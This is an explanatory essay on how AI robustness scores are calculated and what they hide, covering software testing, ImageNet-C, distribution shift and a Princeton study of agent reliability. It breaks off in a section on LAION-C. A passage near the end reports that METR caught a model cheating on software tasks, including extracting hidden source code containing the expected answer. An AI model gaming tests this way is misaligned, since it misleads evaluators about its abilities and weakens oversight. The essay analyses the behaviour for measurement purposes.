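# Robustness as the Share of Correct Outputs under Unexpected Conditions, and What That Share Hides

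## What robustness means and how it becomes a percentage

In artificial intelligence, robustness is a system's ability to keep producing correct outputs when its inputs or surroundings differ from those its developers built or trained it for. Researchers usually report it as a percentage. They assemble a set of unusual inputs, run the system on them and count the correct outputs. If a program that learned to recognise road signs from clear-weather photographs gets 870 of 1,000 foggy photographs right, its robustness score on those photographs is 87%. The term "robustness score" also covers any number calculated from that share.

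The percentage is convenient because it puts very different systems on one scale, but it leaves a lot out. The score is 87% whether the 130 errors are scattered over every kind of sign or all involve stop signs. It also doesn't reflect whether the foggy photographs resemble the fog that drivers will meet. Ordinary software is a good place to see what goes into such a number, because engineers were already calculating robustness percentages for it in the 1990s.

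### Robustness in software engineering

In 1990 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes technical standards, defined robustness in its glossary of software terms as the degree to which software or hardware "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". In *Robustness of software*, Ladkin (2020) traces this wording from the glossary to a 2017 international standard and focuses on the word "degree". Because a degree takes values, such as "seldom" or 98%, he argues that the proper question is how robust a system is, and that "Is this system robust?" has at most a derivative meaning.

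The words "invalid" and "correctly" mean little until someone writes a specification. Ladkin's example is a hospital database of body temperatures. If the programmer declares that a living patient's temperature lies between 35 and 38 °C, an entry of 34 is invalid and the program should reject it, but the same entry is valid if the declared range is 33 to 40. If a nurse measures 38 and types 36 by mistake, the entry is wrong but valid under either range, so a program can accept it and still count as perfectly robust.

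Without a specification, "robust" can mean almost anything. Ladkin reviews English court cases about Horizon, the system that processed transactions for Post Office branches. At the 2010 trial of a sub-postmaster over discrepancies in her branch's accounts, the prosecution called Horizon robust and argued that she would have noticed any computer error. Neither the lawyers nor the judge defined the term. A 2019 civil judgment found that Horizon had produced "phantom transactions", which no user had made, and such errors were very hard for the people at the counter to notice.

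In *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) turned the IEEE definition into a measurement with a method they called Ballista. They were motivated partly by the loss of Ariane 5 flight 501. Engineers had reused navigation software from the Ariane 4, and it failed under the new rocket's flight conditions.

The team tested up to 233 functions of POSIX, a standard interface through which programs open files, handle text and use other operating system services. For each type of input the functions take, such as whole numbers or pointers to places in memory, the team wrote a short list of test values, some ordinary and some awkward. The list for whole numbers included 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the type can hold. Ballista combined the values in every possible way. The function `read`, which takes a file, a memory buffer and a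 length, had 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. Seven functions had more than 5,000 combinations, so the team ran a pseudo-random selection of 5,000 for each, after checking that sampling changed the failure rate by less than one percentage point.

The team chose these values from their own experience of software defects, and small choices could affect the results. On several systems, the function `write` returns normally whenever the length is zero, however bad the other inputs are. It crashes only when a test pairs a valid, non-zero length with an invalid pointer. If the lists had contained only awkward values, `write` could have looked safer than it was.

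Automated testing also needs a way to tell correct behavior from incorrect, and detailed specifications for commercial software are often expensive or unavailable. Kropp and colleagues instead used a rule they called almost trivial: "doesn't crash, doesn't hang". The rule requires no knowledge of what a function is for, so Ballista could not detect silent failures, in which a function accepts a bad input and returns without reporting an error. The published rate also excludes the most severe failures, those that brought down the whole machine, because the team had trouble preserving records across a system crash. HP-UX, Irix and LynxOS each had one function that failed this way. The rate does count two functions on Digital Unix that failed every test, even though the POSIX standard does not require them to recover from the bad addresses they received.

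Between 42% and 63% of the functions on each operating system failed at least one test. The headline failure rates ran from 9.99% for AIX to 22.69% for QNX. (Koopman, one of the three, later took the method to 15 operating systems, as Koopman and DeVale (2000), in *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, describe.)

The team calculated each headline rate by finding the percentage of failed tests for each function and taking the plain mean of those percentages, so a function with thousands of tests counted no more than one with a handful. They considered weighting each function by how often programs call it, but decided against this because applications differ so much in their use of POSIX. Digital Unix and SunOS both supported all 233 functions, and each went through 92,658 tests. Their published failure rates are half a point apart, at 15.07% and 14.55%. Pooling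 the tests (dividing all the failures in the published counts by all the tests) gives 19.8% and 16.6%, a gap of about three points. AIX has a lower rate than Irix by the plain mean (9.99% against 12.62%) but a higher rate when the tests are pooled (18.1% against 16.5%), though the functions tested also differ between these two systems.

### The NIST definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a broader definition for AI systems in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that it is now revising. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST took this wording from an international standard and added that robustness extends to uses nobody initially anticipated and includes keeping harm to people low when a system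 operates in an unexpected setting.

"Maintain its level" and "function correctly" are different requirements. A classifier that is right 60% of the time in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions has maintained its level, while one that drops from 95% to 85% has not, yet the second is right far more often in the unfamiliar conditions. Some derived scores compare the two accuracies, for example as a ratio. A plain percentage of correct outputs also fails to address the concern with harm, since it counts harmless and dangerous errors alike. NIST advises that measurements take account of failures that can do greater harm.

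The definition does not specify which circumstances count. NIST wants developers to pair accuracy figures with clearly defined test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. That advice is hard to apply to robustness because nobody can draw a representative sample of unanticipated uses. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that someone still has to decide what "perform as required" means and which circumstances are relevant.

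### The score as a probability

A distribution describes how likely different inputs and their correct answers are to occur. For a system that reads road signs, foggy photographs are fairly likely on a Scottish motorway in November but very unlikely in Arizona. Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one.

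Call the test distribution Q. The robustness score of a system *f* is then the probability that its output is correct when inputs come from Q:

$$R_Q(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x)\ \text{is correct, given that the right answer is}\ y\big]$$

Here *x* is an input and *y* its correct answer. Nobody can run a system on every possible input, so testers estimate the probability from a sample:

$$\text{estimated score} = \frac{\text{number of correct outputs}}{\text{number of inputs tested}}$$

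If 870 of 1,000 independent random draws give correct outputs, the estimate is 87%, with a margin of about two points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. The margin accounts only for chance variation in the draws, not for any difference between Q and the conditions the system will meet. Many test sets are also not random draws from anything outside the test. Kropp and colleagues said their rates assumed a "flat input distribution" over the values they had picked. In the formula, their Q amounts to choosing a function at random, each equally likely, and then choosing one of that function's tests at random.

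Anyone who wants a number out of the formula has to choose the inputs, the rule for correctness and the method of averaging.

The choice of inputs determines Q, and people dispute which inputs to include because "unexpected" has no agreed boundary. CSET illustrates the range with a program that looks for tumours in medical images. New images from the same scanner are in-distribution. Images from another hospital's scanner differ somewhat, and CSET calls them "near-distribution". CSET reserves "out-of-distribution" for much larger differences, such as a type of tumour that was absent from the training data (in the wider usage above, the other hospital's images are out-of-distribution as well). A good score on one kind of input may be a poor guide to performance on another. In research that CSET funded, a Stanford laboratory evaluated more than 500 image models on five measures of reliability,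 including accuracy on near-distribution images and the ability to flag out-of-distribution ones. Almost all the changes to training that the laboratory tried improved only one measure. The main exception was pre-training, in which developers first train a model on a broader, loosely related task.

The tumour example also shows that the rule for correctness can depend on the input. For an image from another scanner, the correct output is the right diagnosis. For a tumour of an unknown type, the program can't give the right diagnosis, and the best it can do is flag the image as unfamiliar. A tester who accepts only diagnoses will count that flag as an error, but accepting flags for every image would give full marks to a program that flags everything. For a language-model agent, which carries out tasks by calling software tools, the rule has to cover actions as well as answers. If an agent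 books the right flight but pays for it twice, someone has to decide whether the task counts as done.

The method of averaging determines how much each result counts. Suppose a tester runs a text classifier on two perturbations, or deliberate changes to the input: 900 messages with spelling errors and 100 messages in dialect. If the classifier gets 90% of the misspelt messages and 50% of the dialect messages right, it is correct on 86% of all 1,000 messages, but the plain mean of the two percentages is 70%. Both calculations are sound. The 86% applies to a setting in which nine messages in ten are misspelt, and the 70% to one in which the two kinds are equally common.

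### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a system was trained or tested on and the one it is later used on. It takes several forms, depending on what changes.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. For example, a phone app that names garden plants may have been trained on photographs taken on sunny afternoons, and its owner starts using it at dusk. The new pictures are darker, but the correct name for each plant is the same.

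In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change instead. For example, spam might rise from one in ten of the messages an email filter receives to one in two, while both spam and ordinary mail read the same as before. An ambiguous message is then more likely to be spam, because spam is more common.

In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, a customer asks a voice assistant when the pharmacy closes on Sundays, using the same words she used last month, but the pharmacy has since changed its hours. Last month's answer is now wrong, and the assistant can't tell that from the question alone.

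Finally, the group shares can change. A group is a subset of inputs with some property in common, whether or not anyone has labelled it, and its group share is the fraction of all inputs that belong to it. Suppose 5% of calls to a company's automated telephone line come from Glasgow, and this rises to 40% after the company opens a shop there. Callers from Glasgow and elsewhere speak as they did before, and only the mix of callers has changed. Researchers often call this subpopulation shift.

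These forms overlap. If the groups are "spam" and "not spam", a change in group shares is the same as a change in how often each answer occurs. A real change of setting often combines several forms. For example, a hospital that installs a tumour detector may have a different scanner, older patients and a higher rate of disease than the hospital that supplied the training images.

### Overall accuracy and group accuracy

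A simple identity connects the accuracy on all inputs with the accuracy on each group. If every input belongs to exactly one group, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_{g} \text{group share}_g \times \text{group accuracy}_g$$

Overall accuracy is the sum of each group's accuracy multiplied by that group's share of the inputs. Suppose 40% of callers to the telephone line are from Glasgow, and the system understands 80% of them and 95% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 calls, the system gets 320 of the 400 from Glasgow right and 570 of the other 600, for a total of 890, or 89%. The identity gives the same figure: 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.89.

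The identity is exact because it only groups the correct outputs before counting them. It holds for any division of the inputs, including those nobody has thought of, as long as each input belongs to exactly one group, since a call in two groups would be counted twice.

Both ways of averaging the Ballista results fit the same formula, with failure rates in place of accuracies and each function as a group. On Digital Unix, the plain mean over functions gives `read` a weight of 1/233, or about 0.4%, while pooling the tests gives it a weight of 3,120/92,658, or about 3.4%.

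## How the scores are calculated, and why they can rank systems differently

Testers measure a system's accuracy on normal inputs and on altered ones. Some report the accuracy on altered inputs as the score, while others subtract it from the normal accuracy or divide it by the normal accuracy. These calculations can rank the same systems differently.

### Accuracy, drop and ratio

Write Acc₀ for a system's accuracy on normal inputs and Acc₁ for its accuracy on altered inputs. The drop and the ratio are then

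$$\text{drop} = \text{Acc}_0 - \text{Acc}_1 \qquad\qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{\text{Acc}_1}{\text{Acc}_0}$$

Take two systems:

| | Normal accuracy | Accuracy on altered inputs | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 0.80 |
| System B | 75% | 66% | 9 points | 0.88 |

A gets more of the altered inputs right, but B has the smaller drop and the higher ratio.

Accuracy on altered inputs measures how often the system will be right in those conditions, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. A is the better choice here. It is also more accurate on normal inputs, so it will produce more correct outputs under any mix of the two. If half the inputs are altered, A is right 81% of the time and B 70.5%.

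The drop measures how many extra errors the change of conditions causes, which matters to anyone who has planned around normal performance. Suppose a company employs people to correct the system's mistakes, and 1,000 altered inputs arrive in a day. With A the staff face 280 errors instead of the usual 100, and with B they face 340 instead of 250. B leaves them more errors to correct in total, but only 90 more than they expected, compared with 180 more for A.

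The ratio is the fraction of its normal accuracy that a system keeps under unexpected conditions. Researchers find it useful for comparing systems of unequal ability, and for telling whether a new training method helps a system cope with change or just makes it better overall.

The drop and the ratio can also rank systems differently. A third system that goes from 50% to 42% loses 8 points, fewer than B, but its ratio of 0.84 is worse than B's. Both measures give a perfect result to any system whose share of correct outputs stays the same, however low that share is.

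It also matters whether the tester divides accuracies or errors. A system that goes from 99% to 98% keeps nearly all its accuracy, with a ratio of 0.99, yet it makes twice as many errors as before. (A further calculation, effective robustness, compares a system's accuracy on altered inputs with what its normal accuracy would lead one to predict.)

### ImageNet-C and its reference model

A well-known case of this disagreement comes from image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately damaged photographs. The photographs come from ImageNet, a large collection in which a program has to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Software damages them in 15 ways, called corruptions. Three are kinds of noise, such as the speckling in a picture taken in low light,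 and four are kinds of blur. Another four are weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness), and the last four are digital (changed contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of the test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that networks would be tested on damage they had not seen, though the corruptions may no longer be unexpected for newer models.

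Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compared every network with a reference model, AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images a network gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. Its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the unweighted average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a later network, has a corruption error of 57 for brightness, so it makes 57% as many mistakes as AlexNet on images with altered brightness.

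Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each mistake counts. AlexNet gets 56.5% of the brightness images wrong and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, in which stray pixels take on the wrong colour. One percentage point of error on brightness therefore adds about 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one point on impulse noise. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has only these two corruptions, and one network gets 30% of the brightness images and 80% of the noisy ones wrong, while another gets 40% and 68% wrong. The second has the lower average error, 54% against 55%, but the first has the lower mCE, 70 against 72.

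As the example shows, the choice of baseline can affect how systems rank. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline would do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into the plain average. That is true if the aim is only a common scale. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a paper on a training method, reports the plain average next to the mCE. It also notes that research groups had used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C, and specifies whose AlexNet figures it used. Readers need that information to tell whether mCEs from two papers are comparable.

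The mCE rewards a network for being accurate in general as well as for coping with damage. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative corruption error, which replaces each error rate with the increase over the error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

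This is the drop from the previous section, again measured against AlexNet's. The two averages lead to quite different conclusions about the same networks:

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |

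ResNet-50 scores far better than AlexNet on mCE but slightly worse on relative mCE, where VGG-19 scores much worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed" from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better accuracy explained most of the apparent progress. Other designs did improve on both measures. DenseNet-121, for example, makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones.

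The conclusion about ResNet depends on measuring the drop in accuracy, though. Multiplying ResNet-50's published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives its ordinary accuracy on the damaged images, which is about 39%, down from 76% on clean ones. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to about 21%. The drops are close, at 37 and 35 percentage points, but ResNet-50 keeps about 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet only 37%, so the ratio would have shown a large improvement. Both measures are reasonable. They differ because AlexNet had less accuracy to lose, so a similar drop removed a larger share of it.

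### Equal weights

Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, with each corruption weighted by its approximate real-world frequency. Nobody has those frequencies for cameras in general, and the mCE weights all 15 corruption types equally. This equal weighting resembles the "flat input distribution" that Kropp and colleagues assumed for operating systems.

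Taken as estimates of frequency, equal weights imply that pictures through frosted glass are as common as compressed pictures, and that severe fog is as common as faint mist. Each picture also has one main thing wrong with it, so there are no blurred photographs of snow. The weights also depend on which corruptions are on the list. Blur has four types and noise three, so blur gets 27% of the total weight and noise 20%. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, including another noise and another blur. Putting these in the main set instead would have changed every weight.

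Whether a system suits a particular user can depend on how the score is weighted. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran images through noise-removal software before passing them to ResNet-50. The mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1 because the software smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise, which outweighed the gains on noisy ones. The software makes the equally weighted score worse, but it might still help a camera that works only at night and produces mostly noisy pictures.

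The average also hides large differences between types of corruption. ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105 includes scores of 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, but 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for stretching. ResNet-50 would therefore rank above AlexNet for someone who puts more weight on weather, but below it for someone who works with heavily compressed images.

All these measures count correct answers, so they can miss changes in individual answers. If a perturbation makes a network get ten more images wrong and ten others right, its accuracy stays the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore built a companion set, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which a picture changes a little from frame to frame, and measured how often a network's answer changed. ResNet-18 gave a different answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the picture slowly changed in size. This measure produces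 yet another ranking. ResNet-18 has a better mCE than VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9) but a worse flip rate relative to AlexNet's (72.8 against 66.9). A low flip rate alone doesn't show that a network is accurate, since a network that gives every frame the same label never flips.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Language-model agents are open to many more kinds of disturbance than image classifiers, because they read instructions, call tools and act on what the tools return. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University published a set of measurements for these agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service,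 where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The main results use only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because another team had found errors in the other 24.

Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. For robustness they ran three separate tests:

- **Tool faults.** The software around the agent interfered with 20% of tool calls, most often with a timeout, a server error or a message that the agent had made too many requests.
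- **Altered environments.** The information stayed the same but its format changed. A departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, for example, and a field called `flight_number` became `flightNumber`.
- **Reworded prompts.** GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the way people really type, with abbreviations, typos and missing punctuation.

Each test yields a ratio with a cap:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_1}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

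The robustness score is the plain average of the three ratios. Rabanser and colleagues chose ratios to measure reliability separately from capability. They argue that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how they respond to a rewording, and that a less capable agent can still be reliable within its limits.

They found that most models scored close to 1 on tool faults and altered environments, and that rewording separated the models much more. They called this counterintuitive, since the agents handled real technical failures well but did worse when a request was reworded. The table in *Robustness on GAIA*, from Princeton's public Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), lists 12 agents with rewording scores between 0.60 and 0.94. But four of the 12 also scored only 0.67 to 0.78 on altered environments, and all four had a normal accuracy below 35%.

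Agents may have scored well on tool faults partly because of how the test works. According to the paper's pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. If the experiments followed that code, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) ended in an error that reached the agent. An agent making 20 calls per attempt would encounter at least one such error in roughly a third of its attempts. Rabanser and colleagues say that their tests cover only some of the disruptions agents face in practice.

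### What the cap and the average discard

Two small Anthropic models are an example of how the scores can rank systems differently. Their figures come from Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku* and Princeton HAL's *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, and cover the 26 airline tasks. The pages date from different updates of the site, one with 15 agents and the other with 13, so small differences mean little.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
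|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 20.5% | 42.3% |
| Tool faults | 1.000 | 0.806 |
| Altered environments | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| Reworded prompts | 1.000 | 0.737 |
| Robustness score | 0.979 | 0.848 |

Claude 3 Haiku has a nearly perfect robustness score but fails four tasks in five. Claude 3.5 Haiku loses about a quarter of its accuracy when the prompts are reworded, but its accuracy is still about 31%. Claude 3 Haiku would have matched that only if rewording had raised its accuracy by half.

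The cap makes it impossible to check whether that happened, because a score of 1.000 can mean that accuracy stayed the same or rose by any amount. Some rises will be luck, particularly for weak agents. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 20.5% is about five successes, so one more or one fewer moves the ratio by nearly 0.2. At 80% accuracy, the same change moves it by about 0.05. The cap lowers the average because it removes lucky rises but still counts unlucky falls. For example, ratios of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 average 1 without the cap and 0.93 with it.

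Because the robustness score is an average, agents with different weaknesses can score almost the same. In HAL's GAIA table, one agent scores 1.00 for tool faults, 0.94 for altered environments and 0.70 for rewording, which gives it a robustness score of 0.88. Another scores 0.81, 0.97 and 0.84 on the same tests, for a robustness score of 0.87. The first agent better suits a company with unreliable servers and carefully written prompts, while the second better suits one with good servers and hurried customers. High scores on the easy tests can also offset a low one. The agent at the top of the GAIA leaderboard on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page has a robustness score of 0.91, with 0.99 for tool faults and 0.98 for altered environments, which implies only about 0.76 for rewording.

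The same problem appears among stronger agents. In Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 83.1% accuracy ranks eighth with a robustness score of 0.94, while an agent with 44.6% accuracy ranks second with 0.98. The eighth-ranked agent still gets about 77% of the tasks right after rewording, compared with about 44% for the second-ranked agent.

Reporting results at several levels of disturbance loses less information than reporting a single average. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) measures success over repeated runs at different strengths of task perturbation and rates of tool failure, and presents the results as a surface over these conditions. Readers can then look up the conditions closest to their own. Systems are harder to rank by a surface than by a single number, which is presumably one reason single averages remain popular.

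### Why safety is not in the total

Rabanser and colleagues average robustness, consistency and predictability into an overall reliability score, but they leave safety out. They measured safety by having a language model read the records of each task and look for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a failure to check a customer's identity. The safety score is

$$\text{safety} = 1 - \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

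They keep safety out of the total score because serious violations are rare and would barely change an average. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would lose almost nothing in the total. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint that an agent must meet whatever its other scores are.

The objection also applies to the safety score, which is an average over tasks. In Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the agent ranked third breaks a rule in 3% of tasks, and its violations have an average severity of 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Its safety score is 0.98. Readers have to look at the two components to see that its rare violations tend to be severe.

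Leaving safety out of the total also causes a problem, because people will rank agents by the total anyway. Claude 3 Haiku has an overall reliability of 0.70 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.68, although Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 33%. If safety counted as a fourth equal part, Claude 3.5 Haiku would rank higher, with 0.71 to Claude 3 Haiku's 0.66. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their total is incomplete and that other weights may suit other uses.

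### The rule for correctness

Every formula so far starts from a count of correct outputs, which depends on what the tester accepts as correct. Some changes to that rule affect accuracy a great deal but barely change the ratio. Suppose an agent gets 80% of τ-bench's 26 sound tasks right normally and 72% after a perturbation, but is always marked wrong on the other 24 because their answer keys are faulty. Over all 50 tasks, its accuracies are 41.6% and 37.4%. The drop shrinks from 8 points to about 4, but the ratio is still 0.90. HAL's results fit this. On the sound tasks, the eight most robust agents have accuracies between 44.6% and 83.1%. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* uses all 50 tasks, and its eight most robust agents have accuracies between 32.0% and 54.4%. Their robustness scores barely differ, at 0.94 to 0.99 on the sound tasks and 0.94 to 0.98 on the full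 set.

Giving partial credit can change which system ranks higher. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, list several ways to score an agent's tool calls, including the share of tasks in which every call is right and the average share of required calls that are right. If each task needs four calls, an agent that always gets three right scores 0% on the first measure and 75% on the second. An agent that gets every call right on half the tasks and none right on the rest scores 50% on both. The all-or-nothing measure seems the better guide for booking a flight, where getting three of four steps right may still leave the customer without a ticket.

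A recent example comes from a measure of capability, though the same difficulty would arise in a robustness test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

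METR's estimates depend almost entirely on what to do with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The choice of rule also affects the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A score of over 270 hours would put it ahead of both.

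Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures is reasonable for measuring how much work the model completes within the rules, but it may underrate a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer, even if it didn't use the skill the task was supposed to test. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

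## Deciding which inputs count as unexpected

A robustness score describes performance under unexpected conditions only if the test inputs were unexpected. People use "unexpected" in three senses, and an input can be unexpected in one sense but ordinary in another.

An input may count as unexpected because the training data contained nothing similar, because the designers did not foresee it, or because it falls outside the conditions for which the developer declared the system fit. NIST's definition of reliability, which CSET quotes, depends on the last of these, since it covers performance only "under given conditions".

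A developer might use photographs from the web to train a program that reads road signs, then declare the program fit for dry, clear weather, by day or night.

| Input | Absent from the training data? | Unforeseen by the designers? | Outside the declared conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign in fog (some web photographs show fog, and the developer ruled it out on purpose) | No | No | Yes |
| A sign at night (the developer meant to collect night photographs but never did) | Yes | No | No |
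| A sign half covered by a sticker (a few web photographs show this, but nobody on the team noticed) | No | Yes | No |

Errors on these inputs call for different remedies. In fog, the driver needs a warning that the conditions are beyond the program's abilities. At night, the developer has promised that the program will work without having the data to support that promise. The sticker is missing from the designers' list of hazards, although the program may well handle it correctly. A tester also needs different sources to check each claim, namely the training data, the design records and the specification.

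Researchers who build robustness tests mostly count an input as unexpected if it is absent from the training data, but an input can be new in some respects and familiar in others. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noted that the field had no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data. They describe a classifier trained to tell waterbirds from land birds, using photographs that mostly show waterbirds against water. For this classifier, a photograph of a boat on water shows a new object against a familiar background.

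Ming and colleagues tested how well software could flag unfamiliar pictures when it was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. In one setting, 70% of the waterbirds in the training data had a water background. The software wrongly accepted 74% of pictures with a familiar background but no bird, compared with 37% of pictures that were unfamiliar in both respects. On average, the classifier labelled 94% of the birdless water scenes "waterbird". A test of only wholly unfamiliar pictures would have made the software look much better.

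### Keeping perturbations out of training

Publishing a test makes its contents less unexpected. Once a public test includes fog, developers can add foggy photographs to their training data or keep whichever training method raises the fog score. Neither is necessarily cheating, and a product that has to work in fog should be trained for it. But the score then measures performance under a condition the developer prepared for.

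Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) partly answered this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* by keeping whole types of perturbation out of development. They studied adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for a change to an image that makes a model fail. They defined an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer does not know about and that leaves the right answer unchanged. In one of their examples, developers train an ad blocker on the last generation of adverts, and advertisers then alter the pixels to get past it.

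They reserved six types of attack for testing. Four were new: fog, snow, JPEG compression and a patterned texture called Gabor noise. Another warps the image, and the last changes pixels within a limit on the total change. Developers could train against anything else. For each reserved attack *A*, the score compares a model's accuracy with the best that direct training had achieved:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

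Here $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$ are six strengths of the attack, and ATA is the highest accuracy that a reference network reached after training on that attack. A score of 100 therefore means that a model performs about as well as if its developer had known about the attack in advance.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 of ImageNet's categories. Some of them practised against an attack that may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount:

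| Largest change per pixel in training | Accuracy on clean images | Score on the practised attack | Average score on the six reserved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack in training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Light training helped against both the practised attack and the reserved ones. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 then raised the score on the practised attack by 17 points but lowered it on the reserved ones by nearly 5. Anyone who tested only the practised attack would have chosen one of the two heaviest settings. Training against a single attack reached an average of at most 50.7 on the reserved attacks, about half of what direct preparation achieves. Training against two attacks at once took twice the computing and reached 50.9.

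Reserving types works only while developers keep to the agreement, and it doesn't establish how different the reserved types are from those used in training. One of the six belongs to the same mathematical family as the pixel attacks used in training, so a network might do well on it because it has trained on something similar. Types also don't stay unforeseen. Fog, snow and JPEG compression had already appeared in ImageNet-C, the set of damaged photographs described earlier, though in random versions not tuned to cause errors.

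### LAION-C and its artificial distortions

When developers trained image classifiers on ImageNet's curated photographs, they could treat blur or heavy compression in a test image as unexpected. Many now train on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that such collections probably contain every realistic kind of damage, so a high score on ImageNet-C, a test that uses damaged images, may reflect training on similar images. They built a replacement test from six distortions so artificial that few images with them should exist online.

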